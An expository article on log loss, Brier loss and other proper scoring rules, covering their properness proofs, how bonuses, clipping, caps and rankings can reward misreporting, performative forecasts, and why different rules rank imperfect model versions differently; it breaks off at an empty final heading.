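# Log Loss and Other Proper Scoring Rules as Incentives When Forecasting Models Are Ranked Across Versions

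## What is scored, what is ranked and what is rewarded

A scoring rule is a formula that assigns a number to a probability forecast, given the outcome. Meteorologists use scoring rules to check rain forecasts, forecasting websites use them to grade their users, and machine-learning engineers use them to fit models and compare successive releases. A rule is proper if forecasters expect their best score when they report the probability they actually believe. The best-known proper rule is the logarithmic score, which machine-learning engineers call log loss.

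A proper scoring rule guarantees that honesty gives the best expected score on a single forecast. People who build forecasting models usually also average the scores, rank successive versions by them, and pay or promote somebody based on the result. Under that whole arrangement, honest forecasting can be a losing strategy even if it is the best one for each forecast.

A model-builder is the person or team that decides which probabilities a model reports and that gains or loses by its scores. From time to time the builder replaces one version of the model with another, and evaluators compare the two. For each yes-or-no question, the builder believes the probability of yes is p, and the model reports q. A loss then scores q against the outcome x, which is 1 for yes and 0 for no, and a lower loss is better. The report is truthful when q equals p. The evaluators see q and x but never p, so they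 cannot check honesty directly and can only try to give the builder no reason to misreport.

### Log loss and Brier loss

Log loss is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to what happened:

log loss = −ln q if the event happens, −ln(1 − q) if it does not

Brier loss is the squared difference between the report and the outcome:

Brier loss = (q − x)²

Suppose that the probability of rain tomorrow is 0.70. Version 1 of a model says 0.60 and version 2 says 0.70.

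| | Rain | No rain |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1 (0.60), log loss | 0.511 | 0.916 |
| Version 2 (0.70), log loss | 0.357 | 1.204 |
| Version 1 (0.60), Brier loss | 0.16 | 0.36 |
| Version 2 (0.70), Brier loss | 0.09 | 0.49 |

Version 2 has the lower loss on both measures if it rains, but version 1 does if it stays dry, even though version 2 gave the right probability. One day's weather is therefore poor evidence of which version is better.

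The two losses differ most in how they treat confident mistakes. Brier loss never exceeds 1, while log loss is infinite if a model gives probability zero to something that then happens. According to the *Scores FAQ* of Metaculus, a public forecasting website, moving from 99% to 99.9% raises a forecaster's log score by about 0.009 if they are right and lowers it by about 2.3 if they are wrong. The site prevents infinite losses by restricting yes-or-no forecasts to between 0.1% and 99.9%. Bickel (2010), in *Scoring Rules and Decision Analysis Education*, allowed forecasts of zero when he graded university exams by a logarithmic rule. Any student who put zero on a correct answer had to drop the class or take an F, unless the student had asked beforehand for zeros to count as some small number.

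Authors use different signs and scales for scores. *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2004) treats a score as a reward to maximise, so its inequalities are reversed for losses. Brier's formula adds up the squared errors for every class. With two classes, rain and no rain, it counts the same squared error twice and ranges from 0 to 2, so the Brier losses in the table are half what his formula gives.

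### What a dishonest report can earn

Squares and logarithms may look like needless trouble when a simpler loss is to hand: one minus the probability that the model gave to what happened. A model that said 0.70 would lose 0.30 on a wet day and 0.70 on a dry one. Now consider a builder who believes 0.70 and is free to report any q. The expected loss is

0.70 × (1 − q) + 0.30 × q = 0.70 − 0.40q

and this falls steadily as q rises. The honest report costs 0.42 on average. A report of 1.00, certain rain, costs 0.30. The builder saves 0.12 a question by claiming a certainty they do not have.

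The linear rule likewise pulls forecasts below one half towards zero. Metaculus gives the example of forecasting whether a fair die will land on six. Someone who reports the true 17% averages 0.72 points, while someone who reports 5% averages 0.80.

Under a linear rule, a reader can't undo the exaggeration because different beliefs lead to the same report. In Bickel's example, one student thinks an answer is 85% likely and another thinks it is 51% likely. Both do best by reporting 100%, so they get the same mark. A third student, at 49%, puts everything on the other answer and gets a very different mark from the student at 51%, although the two know almost the same amount.

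Brier loss removes the incentive to claim certainty. A forecaster who believes an event has a probability of 0.70 has an expected Brier loss of 0.21 when reporting 0.70 and 0.30 when reporting 1. Under log loss, the expected losses are 0.611 and infinity.

To state the property in general, write L(q, x) for the loss on report q when the outcome is x, and write

E(q; p) = p × L(q, 1) + (1 − p) × L(q, 0)

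for the loss that a builder with belief p expects from report q. A loss is proper if no report has a lower expected loss than the truthful one:

E(p; p) ≤ E(q; p) for every belief p and every report q

It is strictly proper if every other report is worse:

E(p; p) < E(q; p) whenever q differs from p

Log loss and Brier loss are both strictly proper, while counting wrong calls is proper only in the looser sense. Suppose a report above one half counts as a call for rain, with a loss of 1 for a wrong call and 0 for a right one. A builder who believes 0.70 then expects a loss of 0.30 from reporting 0.70, and the same loss from reporting 0.60 or 0.99. The honest report has no advantage, and versions 1 and 2 tie on every such question. Zhang and Ding make a similar point in *Scoring Rules* with bets at even odds. One forecaster knows that some events have a 60% chance, and another, Jean, always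 treats them as certain. They place identical bets, so their scores never differ. Noarov (2025) calls rules that allow ties of this kind "weakly proper".

### Where the rules came from

Glenn Brier proposed the squared rule as a remedy for gaming. He worked at the US Weather Bureau, where forecast verification had been contentious for decades. In *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, Brier (1950) observed that a forecaster often finds it easier to work out how possible forecasts would affect the score than to analyse the weather, which leads to what he called "hedging" or "playing the system". Under his rule, forecasters would state probabilities and take the squared error as their score. He predicted that anyone who wrote down only zeros and ones without the skill to justify them would soon find he was "fooling nobody but himself".

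Brier's worked example has ten forecasts, with rain on three of the ten occasions. The actual forecasts scored 0.19 on his doubled scale. A forecaster unable to tell one occasion from another would have done best to say 0.3 every time, for a score of 0.42. Saying 0.2 every time would have scored 0.44. Brier showed that the best constant forecast over a series is the event's observed frequency, which is a narrower result than the modern definition of a proper score requires. He inferred from it that the score encourages unbiased estimates in general.

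I. J. Good proposed the logarithmic rule in 1952. Credit for properness is less settled, because Noarov takes the definition from Good, while Leonard Savage named Brier's paper as the earliest known reference to proper rules. Savage's 1971 paper shifted the emphasis from checking forecasts to drawing out what a person believes, and it characterised the whole family of proper rules. Gneiting and Raftery later made that characterisation rigorous. Each strictly proper rule corresponds to a strictly convex function, so there are infinitely many of them. The closing section of Savage's paper is about practical use, and Sono (2006) reprints much of it in *個人的確率の抽出に関する1971年のサヴェジ氏の論文の第10節について*. There Savage describes an expert as "a mechanism, possibly with human components", that generates numbers for somebody else to use in place of their own probabilities, which also describes a forecasting model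 well.

### An honest forecast can still be wrong

Properness concerns only whether the report matches the builder's belief, which may itself be wrong. Version 1's report of 0.60 could have come about in two ways. The builder may have believed 0.60 and reported it truthfully, though the belief was off by ten points. Or the builder may have correctly believed 0.70 but shaded the report towards one half for safety. The losses are the same in both cases, 0.511 with rain and 0.916 without. A strictly proper loss gives the builder a reason not to shade the report, but it cannot correct a mistaken belief.

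Brier had seen something similar in his own data, a series of 85 rain forecasts. The stated probabilities rose with the observed frequency of rain but did not match it, and he concluded that the forecaster should adjust his scale. The paper does not suggest that the forecaster was being dishonest.

A builder who learns more can still expect a lower loss, so a proper loss rewards learning to some extent, and how much depends on the rule. *Binary Scoring Rules that Incentivize Precision* (Neyman, Noarov and Weinberg, 2020) studies an expert who must forecast tomorrow's flip of a biased coin and can flip the coin today at a fixed cost per flip. Every proper rule leads the expert to report the resulting estimate truthfully, but the rules differ in how strongly they encourage a precise one. A team that treats Brier loss and log loss as interchangeable because both are strictly proper may therefore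 overlook a difference in how hard its builders will work.

### From a loss to a ranking to a reward

Computing a loss, ranking the versions and rewarding the builder are separate steps, and properness applies only to the first. Bickel, following Robert Winkler, distinguishes between using a scoring rule before the event, to give the forecaster a reason to be truthful, and using it afterwards, to judge the forecast. Any strictly proper rule gives the forecaster that reason, but which one is best for judging forecasts, and so for ranking versions, is debatable.

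Even the loss depends on observing the outcome whatever the forecast was, which organisations do not always do. Savage's example was a geologist who advises a company on where to drill. If the company drills only where the geologist is hopeful, it never tests the sites the geologist wrote off, so no scoring contract can cover them.

Versions can be ranked by averaging each one's losses and sorting the averages. Savage considered a similar rule, under which, until you know more, you use the expert whose past opinions would have earned you the most. He thought this was often a good rule when the record is long but "silly" when it is meagre, and he denied that any such rule could be objectively valid. The ranking also depends on the choice of loss. Bickel's students answered questions under a logarithmic rule. When he rescored the same answers with a quadratic rule, about 6% of students on a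 typical question ranked below someone who had put less probability on the correct answer. His questions had four possible answers, and this reversal cannot happen when there are only two.

Averaging scores also gives forecasters a reason to be selective about which questions they answer, even if every forecast they make is honest. A reference page also called *Scoring Rules*, on the AI-safety research discussion site Alignment Forum, points out that ranking people by average Brier score encourages them to skip any question on which they expect to do worse than their current average.

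Most of the damage to truthful reporting can occur in the reward, and a small change to the payment rule is enough to cause it. Suppose a manager pays the builder 100 dollars minus 50 times the log loss. The builder's expected pay is highest when the expected loss is lowest, so truthful reporting remains best. Now suppose the manager instead pays a flat bonus of 100 dollars whenever the log loss on a question is below 0.30. A builder who believes the probability of rain is 0.70 and reports it will have a loss of 0.357 if it rains and 1.204 if it doesn't, so neither outcome earns the bonus. Reporting 0.75 lowers the loss on a wet day to 0.288, which earns the bonus with probability 0.70. The false report therefore raises the builder's expected pay from 0 to 70 dollars, even though log loss is still strictly proper.

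Economists have a term for reward schemes that avoid this. A scheme is incentive compatible if truthful reporting is each participant's best strategy. Let builder i have the belief p_i, and let the reward R_i depend on that builder's report, on the other builders' reports r and on the outcome x. The condition, with expectations taken under builder i's own beliefs, is

E[R_i(p_i, r, x)] ≥ E[R_i(q, r, x)] for every builder i and every alternative report q

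In the strong form of the condition, truthful reporting is each builder's best choice whatever the others report. In the weaker form, it need be best only when the others are truthful too. For a single builder whose pay falls in proportion to a proper loss, the condition is the same as properness. If builders are paid for improving on the previous version, or the best-ranked entry wins a prize, the condition has to be checked separately. Bickel notes that strictly proper rules are no longer strictly proper for students who care about their rank, although he saw little sign of the problem in his own classes.

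Paying forecasters in proportion to their loss can also distort their reports, because people do not value money in proportion to its amount. Savage saw that large stakes make experts think harder but also tempt them to report numbers that reflect their attitude to risk. He hoped that small or even symbolic payments would avoid this problem. Bickel estimated that cautious students should shade their answers by no more than about 0.03, as long as no single question carries too much weight.

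Metaculus publicly scores, ranks and rewards forecasters in its tournaments. Each forecast receives a log score. The site subtracts the average log score of everyone else on the question and multiplies by 100 to get a Peer score. It ranks forecasters by the sum of their Peer scores, with some questions weighted differently. Each forecaster's share of the prize money is proportional to the square of that sum, and a negative sum earns nothing. If only two forecasters finish above zero, one with 200 points and the other with 100, the first takes four fifths of the money. Metaculus describes the method as "essentially proper" for a tournament with enough independent questions. With only a few questions, a forecaster has some reason to gamble, because squaring makes a lucky total raise the prize by more than an unlucky one lowers it.

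## Why the honest probability minimises expected log loss

For log loss, the expected loss from reporting q with belief p is

E(q; p) = −p ln q − (1 − p) ln(1 − q)

Hold the belief fixed and differentiate with respect to the report:

dE/dq = −p/q + (1 − p)/(1 − q) = (q − p) / (q(1 − q))

The denominator is positive for any q strictly between 0 and 1, so the slope has the same sign as q − p. Expected loss therefore falls as q rises towards p and increases once q passes p, so q = p is the only minimum. If the builder is certain, so that p is 0 or 1, one of the two terms in E disappears and the best report is still p.

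If the builder believes the probability is 0.70, the expected loss is 0.611 for reporting 0.70, 0.632 for reporting 0.60 and 0.765 for reporting 0.90. Overshooting by twenty points adds about seven times as much expected loss as undershooting by ten. The expected-loss curve is almost flat very close to 0.70, so small misreports add little.

### More than two outcomes

Now let exactly one of m outcomes happen. The builder believes in probabilities p_1 to p_m and the model reports q_1 to q_m. The expected log loss is −Σ p_i ln q_i, and adding and subtracting the same sum splits it in two:

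−Σ p_i ln q_i = −Σ p_i ln p_i + Σ p_i ln(p_i / q_i)

The first sum on the right is the Shannon entropy of the belief, a measure of how uncertain the builder is. It does not depend on the report, so no report can reduce it. The second sum is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, the extra loss that the builder expects from reporting q while believing p. Lindgren (2026), in *Proper scoring rules for prediction assessment*, uses the fact that this divergence is never negative to prove that log loss is strictly proper.

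That fact follows from the inequality ln t ≤ t − 1, which holds for every positive t and is an equality only at t = 1. Put t = q_i / p_i and sum over the outcomes that the builder thinks possible:

Σ p_i ln(q_i / p_i) ≤ Σ p_i (q_i / p_i − 1) = Σ q_i − 1 ≤ 0

The left side is minus the divergence, so the divergence is at least zero, and it equals zero only when every q_i equals p_i.

In the rain example the entropy is 0.611. Version 1's report of 0.60 adds a divergence of 0.022 and version 2's report of 0.70 adds nothing. *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (Waghmare and Ziegel, 2025) describes how every proper loss splits into its own entropy and divergence. For Brier loss the entropy is p(1 − p) and the divergence is (q − p)².

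Log loss penalises overconfidence more than the matching underconfidence. A builder who believes 0.90 but reports 0.99 adds 0.144 to their expected log loss, while one who believes 0.99 but reports 0.90 adds 0.071. Under the Brier score, both misreports would add the same amount to the expected score.

### Which function has to be convex

Log loss is a convex function of the reported probability, meaning that a straight line between two points on its graph never dips below the graph. Convexity in the report is neither necessary nor sufficient for a loss to be proper, so it alone does not explain why the honest probability minimises expected log loss.

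Absolute error, the distance between q and x, is convex, but for a yes-or-no event it is the same as the linear loss, under which forecasters can lower their expected loss by falsely claiming certainty. This is because, in Lindgren's account, expected absolute error is smallest at the median of the outcome. If an event has a 70% chance, the median is 1, so forecasting 1 gives a lower expected loss than forecasting the honest 0.7.

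The spherical loss is strictly proper but not convex. It is minus the probability given to what happened, divided by √(q² + (1 − q)²). On a wet day, reports of 0, 0.1 and 0.2 have spherical losses of 0, −0.110 and −0.243. If the loss were convex, the middle value would be at most −0.121, halfway between its neighbours. The table gives the expected losses of a builder who believes the probability is 0.70.

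| Report | Log loss | Brier loss | Absolute error | Spherical loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.632 | 0.22 | 0.46 | −0.749 |
| 0.70 | 0.611 | 0.21 | 0.42 | −0.762 |
| 0.90 | 0.765 | 0.25 | 0.34 | −0.729 |
| 1.00 | infinite | 0.30 | 0.30 | −0.700 |

An improper loss can look reasonable. Lindgren describes an early attempt to improve on squared error by adding the variance of the forecast as a penalty, which gives the familiar form of squared bias plus variance. Gneiting and Raftery found that statisticians were using the same formula to choose between models. The expected value of this loss is lowest when the forecaster claims no uncertainty. For a yes-or-no event, the variance of the forecast is q(1 − q), and adding it to Brier loss gives exactly 1 − q on a wet day and q on a dry one, which is absolute error again.

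The convexity that matters belongs to the builder's best expected reward, seen as a function of the belief. Let the reward S(q, x) be minus the loss. Fix a report and vary the belief, and the expected reward

p × S(q, 1) + (1 − p) × S(q, 0)

is a straight line in p. The line for version 1's report of 0.60 runs from −0.916 at p = 0 to −0.511 at p = 1. Draw one such line for every possible report. At each belief the builder picks the report whose line is highest there, and the heights of those highest lines trace out a curve, G(p). A curve made in this way is always convex. Under a proper loss, the line for report q touches the curve at the belief q and never rises above it anywhere else, so it is a tangent.

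The construction also works backwards. Take any convex curve G, draw the tangent at q, and pay the builder the height of that tangent at 1 if it rains and its height at 0 if it does not:

S(q, 1) = G(q) + (1 − q) G′(q)

S(q, 0) = G(q) − q G′(q)

A builder who believes the probability is p but reports q has an expected score of G(q) + (p − q) G′(q), which is the height at p of the tangent to G drawn at q. A convex curve never falls below its tangents, so the builder's expected score is at most G(p), which reporting p achieves. If G is strictly convex, each tangent touches it at only one point, so every other report has a lower expected score and the rule is strictly proper. The divergence is the vertical gap at p between the curve and the tangent drawn at q, which is the expected score lost by reporting q instead of p.

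This is Savage's characterisation, and it covers every proper rule except irregular ones that allow infinite rewards in the wrong places. Where the curve has a corner, any line that touches it there without crossing it will do in place of a tangent. For m outcomes the formula becomes

S(q, i) = G(q) − Σ_j q_j G′_j(q) + G′_i(q)

Waghmare and Ziegel write the same theorem for losses, with a concave entropy in place of the convex G.

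To obtain log loss, start from minus the Shannon entropy:

G(p) = p ln p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p), with G′(p) = ln p − ln(1 − p)

Substituting these into the two payment formulas and cancelling leaves S(q, 1) = ln q and S(q, 0) = ln(1 − q), which is minus the log loss. For Brier loss, take

G(p) = −p(1 − p), with G′(p) = 2p − 1

The payments are −(1 − q)² and −q². In Gneiting and Raftery's 2005 report, the curve for yes-or-no events is missing its minus sign, which would make it concave. The report's formula for several classes has the correct sign.

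Under absolute error, an honest builder's expected reward is −2p(1 − p), which is convex, but a builder can still gain by misreporting because the lines for fixed reports are not all tangent to this curve. The line showing the expected reward for reporting 0.70 has a slope of 0.4, while the curve has a slope of 0.8 at p = 0.70, so the line crosses the curve. A builder who believes the probability is 0.60 expects −0.48 from reporting 0.60 and −0.46 from reporting 0.70.

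### Locality, addition and infinite losses

Log loss is local, meaning that it depends only on the probability the model gave to the outcome that happened. Suppose two models forecast rain, snow or dry weather. One reports 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, and the other reports 0.6, 0.4 and 0. If it rains, both have a log loss of 0.511. Their Brier losses, summed over the three classes, are 0.24 and 0.32, because Brier loss also depends on how each model divided the remaining 0.4 between snow and dry weather.

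With three or more outcomes, only logarithmic rules are both local and proper. Suppose the loss is a smooth function f of the probability given to the outcome that happened. The builder minimises the expected loss Σ p_i f(q_i) subject to the reports q_i adding up to one, which requires p_i f′(q_i) to be the same for every outcome. If honest reporting is optimal, this must hold when q_i = p_i, so p_i f′(p_i) is the same for every outcome. With three outcomes, two of the probabilities can vary freely, so x f′(x) must be constant for all x, and f must be a multiple of −ln x plus a constant. With only two outcomes, each probability determines the other, so this argument fails and Brier loss is also local.

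Researchers disagree about whether locality is desirable. José Bernardo, who proved a general version of the result in 1979, held that only the probability of the true value should count when judging a scientist's conclusions. Gneiting and Raftery note that atmospheric scientists have argued for rules that are sensitive to distance. If two forecasters gave the same probability to the temperature that occurred, log loss gives them the same score, even if one put the rest of the probability one degree away and the other put it twenty degrees away.

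Log loss adds up over a sequence of conditional forecasts. Suppose a model gives Saturday a 0.70 chance of rain and, if Saturday is wet, gives Sunday 0.80. Its probability of a wet weekend is 0.70 × 0.80 = 0.56. If both days are wet, the daily log losses are 0.357 and 0.223, and their sum, 0.580, is the log loss of a single 0.56 forecast. The logarithm turns the product into a sum, so evaluators get the same total whether they score the days one by one or the weekend's weather as a whole. The two daily Brier losses add up to 0.13, but a single 0.56 forecast has a Brier loss of 0.19. The same arithmetic makes minimising log loss equivalent to maximum likelihood, the standard statistical method of fitting a model to make the observed data as probable as possible.

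The infinite loss on an event that a model gave probability 0 also follows from the tangent picture. The curve for log loss is vertical at 0 and 1, so the tangent at 0 has no finite height anywhere else. A builder who believes 0.001 and reports 0 therefore expects an infinite log loss, even though the event will almost certainly not happen. Under Brier loss, the same misreport raises the expected loss by only one millionth.

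### Clipping probabilities and capping losses

Evaluators often clip reports to avoid infinite losses. Suppose they raise every report below 0.01 to 0.01 and lower every report above 0.99 to 0.99 before scoring. A builder who believes 0.40 still does best only by reporting 0.40, but a builder who believes 0.001 does equally well with any report from 0 to 0.01. The clipped loss is therefore still proper, but no longer strictly proper for beliefs outside the limits. A version that can distinguish a one-in-a-thousand risk from a one-in-a-hundred risk gains nothing in the ranking. Limits closer to 0 and 1, such as those on Metaculus, restrict the problem to rarer events.

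Capping the loss does more damage. Suppose evaluators don't change the reported probabilities but limit the loss on any forecast to 4.605, the log loss when an event given a probability of 0.01 occurs. A builder who believes the chance of rain is 0.98 expects a loss of 0.098 from reporting 0.98 but only 0.092 from reporting 1, because a report of 1 has zero loss if it rains and the capped loss if it doesn't. With this cap, reporting 1 gives a lower expected loss than reporting honestly for every belief between about 0.973 and 1.

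Scoring software can also reward a dishonest report when there are three or more classes, if it raises small probabilities to a floor without lowering the others. With a floor of 0.01, a builder who believes the probabilities are 0.97, 0.02 and 0.01 can report 0.98, 0.02 and 0 instead. The software raises the 0 to 0.01, so the loss on the third outcome is unchanged, while the loss on the first is lower.

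### Why better information pays

The curve that makes honest reporting optimal also means that better information lowers the expected loss. Suppose that a builder with a belief of 0.70 can run a further weather simulation, which will move the belief to 0.90 or 0.50 with equal chances. Without the simulation, the builder reports 0.70 and expects a log loss of 0.611. With it, the builder expects a loss of 0.325 if the belief becomes 0.90 and 0.693 if it becomes 0.50, an average of 0.509. Under Brier loss, the simulation lowers the expected loss from 0.21 to 0.17.

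Waghmare and Ziegel's short proof that entropy is concave explains the gain. Without the simulation, the builder has to report 0.70 on both kinds of day, but with it the builder can make the best report for each kind. Under a proper loss, doing so can't be worse on average. In the picture, the average height of a convex curve at 0.50 and 0.90 is at least its height at 0.70.

The information has value only if the curve bends between those points. If evaluators only count wrong calls, the builder calls rain at 0.70 and can still call it at 0.90 and at 0.50. The expected number of errors is 0.30 with or without the simulation, so a builder who has to pay for simulations would not run this one.

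The amount of bend therefore determines how much work a builder will do. Noarov (2020), in *Will it Rain Tomorrow?*, works this out for the costly coin flips that he studied with Neyman and Weinberg, recast as simulations of the next day's weather. The expert estimates the chance of rain from n simulations and runs another as long as the expected gain in reward exceeds the cost, c. When c is small, one more simulation is worth about p(1 − p) G″(p) / (2n²), where the second derivative G″ measures how sharply the reward curve bends. The expert stops when that value has fallen to c, after about

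n ≈ √( p(1 − p) G″(p) / (2c) )

simulations. For log loss G″(p) is 1/(p(1 − p)), so p cancels and the expert runs about the same number whatever the chance of rain. For Brier loss G″ is 2 everywhere, so the expert does less work on lopsided events. If a simulation costs 0.0001 in units of loss, log loss buys about 71 simulations at any p, while Brier loss buys about 46 when the chance is 0.70 and 22 when it is 0.95. Multiplying Brier loss by a constant would raise both of its figures but leave their ratio alone. Evaluators who ask mostly about unlikely events should therefore expect Brier loss to draw relatively less work on them.

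Higher pay can make up for a weak incentive, but the increase must be large. Paying four times as much per unit of loss only doubles the number of simulations, and an estimate's error shrinks with the square root of that number, so halving the error takes sixteen times the pay. Noarov therefore compares rules that pay the same on average. He assumes that all chances of rain are equally likely and derives an index proportional to the expert's average error when simulations are cheap. The index is about 0.279 for Brier loss and 0.260 for log loss, so log loss yields an error about 7% smaller for the same average pay, though a different rule does best in this model.

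A real builder collects data, checks it and tries methods that may fail, so the effort is less uniform than a series of identical simulations. Wu (2025), in *Trustworthy AI*, treats the choice of scoring rule as an optimisation problem and extends it to forecasters who can choose among several kinds of effort.

### What the proof takes for granted

The proof assumes that the builder wants only to minimise expected loss. For a paid builder, this requires a reward that falls linearly with the loss, unlike a flat bonus or a prize for finishing first. Evaluators can multiply the loss by any positive number, or add an amount that depends only on the outcome, without changing the best report. They can also average losses over a fixed set of questions, because an average of proper scores is also proper, as Lindgren shows.

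The builder must also have no other stake in the report. Suppose that customers prefer forecasts that warn of rain, and the builder earns an extra 0.2 × q from them, in the same units as the loss. With a belief of 0.70, the builder now does best by reporting 0.739. The misreport adds about 0.004 to the expected log loss and brings in about 0.008 from customers. Even a small outside stake distorts the report because expected loss is flat at its minimum. Halving a small misreport cuts its penalty to about a quarter but only halves the gain from customers. Paying more for accuracy shrinks the distortion roughly in proportion but doesn't remove it.

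Finally, the forecast must not change the outcome. John McCarthy stated this assumption explicitly in 1956, and most later work on scoring rules has kept it. The assumption is safe for rain forecasts but less safe for a published forecast of a bank run, which can lead depositors to withdraw their money.

Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, study forecasts that affect what they predict. They treat a forecast as honest if the event has the reported probability once the forecast is out. Suppose 0.70 is the only honest forecast of a run on some bank, and every ten percentage points added to the report make a run two points more likely. The honest report has an expected log loss of 0.611. A report of 0.752 raises the true probability to 0.710 and lowers the expected loss to 0.606. In the decomposition into entropy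 and divergence, the false report adds about 0.004 of divergence but removes about 0.009 of entropy, because it makes the outcome more predictable. When the outcome is independent of the forecast, the builder cannot change the entropy.

Oesterheld and colleagues prove that this can happen under every strictly proper rule, and that when the influence varies smoothly and at random, the best report is almost never an honest one. They also show that under Brier loss on a yes-or-no event, the misreport is at most the strength of the influence (0.2 for the bank) times the report's distance from one half. In their simulations with five outcomes, the average distance between the best report and the resulting probabilities was 0.10. These simulations used toy models with randomly drawn influence, so this figure is a poor guide to the size of the error for any real forecast.

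The available fixes only partly solve the problem. For two outcomes, Oesterheld and colleagues construct rules that bring the best report as close to honesty as evaluators like, provided the forecast's influence on the outcome has a known limit. No proper rule achieves this for three or more outcomes. The stakes under the two-outcome rules vary exponentially from one probability to another, so a mistake near two thirds might cost millions of dollars while the same mistake near one half might cost a few cents. *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022) proposes a simple class of rules that discourages manipulation in a model where audits are possible.

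Sometimes no honest forecast exists. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) gives the example of a forecast of many Covid-19 cases that prevents them by prompting social distancing, while a forecast of few cases prompts no distancing and lets many occur. The paper proposes asking for two forecasts, one with distancing and one without. Both can then be correct, but ordinary proper rules still do not, in general, give forecasters an incentive to report them. One fix the paper offers is to score only an estimate of the divergence, which removes the reward for making the outcome more predictable.

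The final forecast also depends on how the builder produces new versions. Suppose version 1 of the bank forecast says 0.60. Runs then occur with probability 0.68, and a builder who treats that frequency as fixed sets version 2 to 0.68. Under version 2 the probability is 0.696, and later versions approach the honest forecast of 0.70. Oesterheld and colleagues show that repeated refitting like this leads to honest forecasts under suitable conditions. A builder who instead accounts for how each release will change the outcomes, and minimises expected log loss, will settle on 0.752.

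## Ranking two versions that are both wrong

The proof that an honest report minimises expected loss also works if p is the true probability of the event instead of the builder's belief. A version that reports the true probability on every question therefore ranks first in expectation under any strictly proper rule. But the proof does not compare two false reports, and real versions are almost always at least slightly wrong. *Beyond Strictly Proper Scoring Rules* (2020) points out that strictly proper rules can rank imperfect forecasting systems differently.

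Suppose an event has a probability of 0.10. Version A forecasts 0.001 and version B forecasts 0.30. The table gives each version's expected loss minus the expected loss of a forecast of 0.10.

| | Excess log loss | Excess Brier loss |
|---|---|---|
| Version A (0.001) | 0.367 | 0.010 |
| Version B (0.30) | 0.116 | 0.040 |

B ranks first under log loss, and A ranks first under Brier loss. When the event happens, A has a log loss of 6.908 and B has one of 1.204. When it doesn't, A's loss is almost zero and B's is 0.357. The event happens only one time in ten, but A's large loss in those cases is enough to give it the higher average log loss. Adding questions reduces sampling error, which can also reorder two versions, but it would not remove this disagreement between the scoring rules.

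Bickel compared his students on one question at a time, so the reversals he found required questions with at least three possible answers. Once the outcome of a yes-or-no question is known, the forecaster who gave that outcome the higher probability wins under every strictly proper rule. Reversals can occur with two outcomes when evaluators average over many questions or take an expectation over both outcomes.

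Brier loss and log loss can rank two wrong reports differently even when neither report is extreme. If the chance of rain is 0.70, version 1's report of 0.60 and a rival's report of 0.80 tie under Brier loss. *Contrasting Probabilistic Scoring Rules* (2011) proves that log loss favours the report nearer one half in a pair like this, and here the excess log loss is 0.022 for version 1 and 0.028 for the rival. If the rival reports 0.79 instead, its excess loss is lower than version 1's under Brier loss (0.0081 against 0.0100) but still higher under log loss (0.0223 against 0.0216).

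### A proper loss as a sum over decisions

*A General Method for Comparing Probability Assessors* (Schervish, 1989) explains this by connecting proper scoring rules with simple choices between two actions. Suppose a town must decide whether to close a road that may flood. Closing it needlessly causes a loss of t, and leaving it open in a flood causes a loss of 1 − t. Closing has the lower expected loss when the probability of a flood is above t, so t is the town's decision threshold. Other users of the same forecast have other thresholds.

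A forecast leads a user to the wrong decision only if the user's threshold lies between the report q and the true probability p. That decision costs the user |p − t| more in expectation than the right one. Every proper loss on a yes-or-no event adds up decision costs over all thresholds, with some weight w(t) on each. Merkle and Steyvers (2013), in *Choosing a strictly proper scoring rule*, write the loss as

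L(q, 1) = ∫ (1 − t) w(t) dt, over thresholds from q to 1

L(q, 0) = ∫ t w(t) dt, over thresholds from 0 to q

and the excess expected loss is then

E(q; p) − E(p; p) = ∫ |p − t| w(t) dt, over thresholds between p and q

Brier loss has the same weight at every threshold. That weight is 2 on the scale used here, while Merkle and Steyvers set it to 1, which halves the loss. Log loss has weight 1/(t(1 − t)) at threshold t, which is 6.25 at t = 0.20 and about 201 at t = 0.005.

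With version A, users whose thresholds lie between 0.001 and 0.10 leave the road open when they should close it. With version B, users whose thresholds lie between 0.10 and 0.30 close it needlessly. Thresholds below 0.01, where the log weight is very large, account for about 61% of A's excess log loss but only 17% of its excess Brier loss.

Levinstein, a philosopher, reads the theorem as a way to value a probability by the decisions that somebody might base on it. On that reading, evaluators who choose a scoring rule are also choosing how much each kind of decision matters, even if they only meant to measure accuracy. (A user with a single known threshold would want neither of these weightings.)

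If two versions' forecasts are both too high or both too low, the one closer to the true probability misleads only some of the users whom the other misleads, so it has the better expected score under every strictly proper rule. Two such rules can rank the versions differently on a single question only if one forecast is too high and the other too low.

Over a mixed set of questions, though, small errors in any direction can reverse the ranking. Close to the truth, excess log loss is roughly the squared error divided by 2p(1 − p), so an error of one percentage point adds about thirteen times as much log loss on a 2% event as on a 50% event. Suppose half the questions concern 2% events and half concern 50% events. One version forecasts 0.03 for the 2% events, another forecasts 0.52 for the 50% events, and both are otherwise exact. On the questions each gets wrong, the first version has the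 lower excess Brier loss (0.0001 against 0.0004) but the higher excess log loss (0.0019 against 0.0008).

Evaluators can check for this before they choose a rule. *Of Quantiles and Expectiles* (2015) recommends a Murphy diagram, which plots each forecaster's average decision loss at every threshold. If one version's curve is lower everywhere, that version wins under every proper rule, as *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (2023) explains. If the curves cross, the winner depends on how the rule weights the thresholds. *A User-Focused Approach to Evaluating Probabilistic and Categorical Forecasts* (2023) compares two sets of thunderstorm forecasts whose curves cross. The official forecasts did worse than those of a system called AutoFcst at thresholds between 22% and 29%, and as well or better at all others.

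Popular scoring rules can disagree badly on real forecasts. Merkle and Steyvers compared the Brier and log rankings of ten members of the public who had all forecast the same 21 world events on a research website. The rank correlation was only 0.15, where 1 would mean identical rankings and 0 no relation. The forecaster in third place under Brier loss came last under log loss, because some of that person's extreme forecasts were wrong. Researchers used to think that such reversals hardly mattered in practice, and Merkle and Steyvers quote a 1970 claim that different rules give essentially the same ranking when evaluators average the scores. Ten people and 21 questions are too few to show how common such disagreement is.

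Researchers disagree about which rule to follow in that case. *Beyond Strictly Proper Scoring Rules* suggests that evaluators always include the logarithmic score, partly because it is local and can be interpreted directly in bits of information. Merkle and Steyvers prefer to fit the rule to the forecasting domain. On their questions, "yes" usually meant a new conflict or a change of leader, and they thought a rule that treats the two kinds of error differently might be more useful.

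### When every proper rule gives the same ranking

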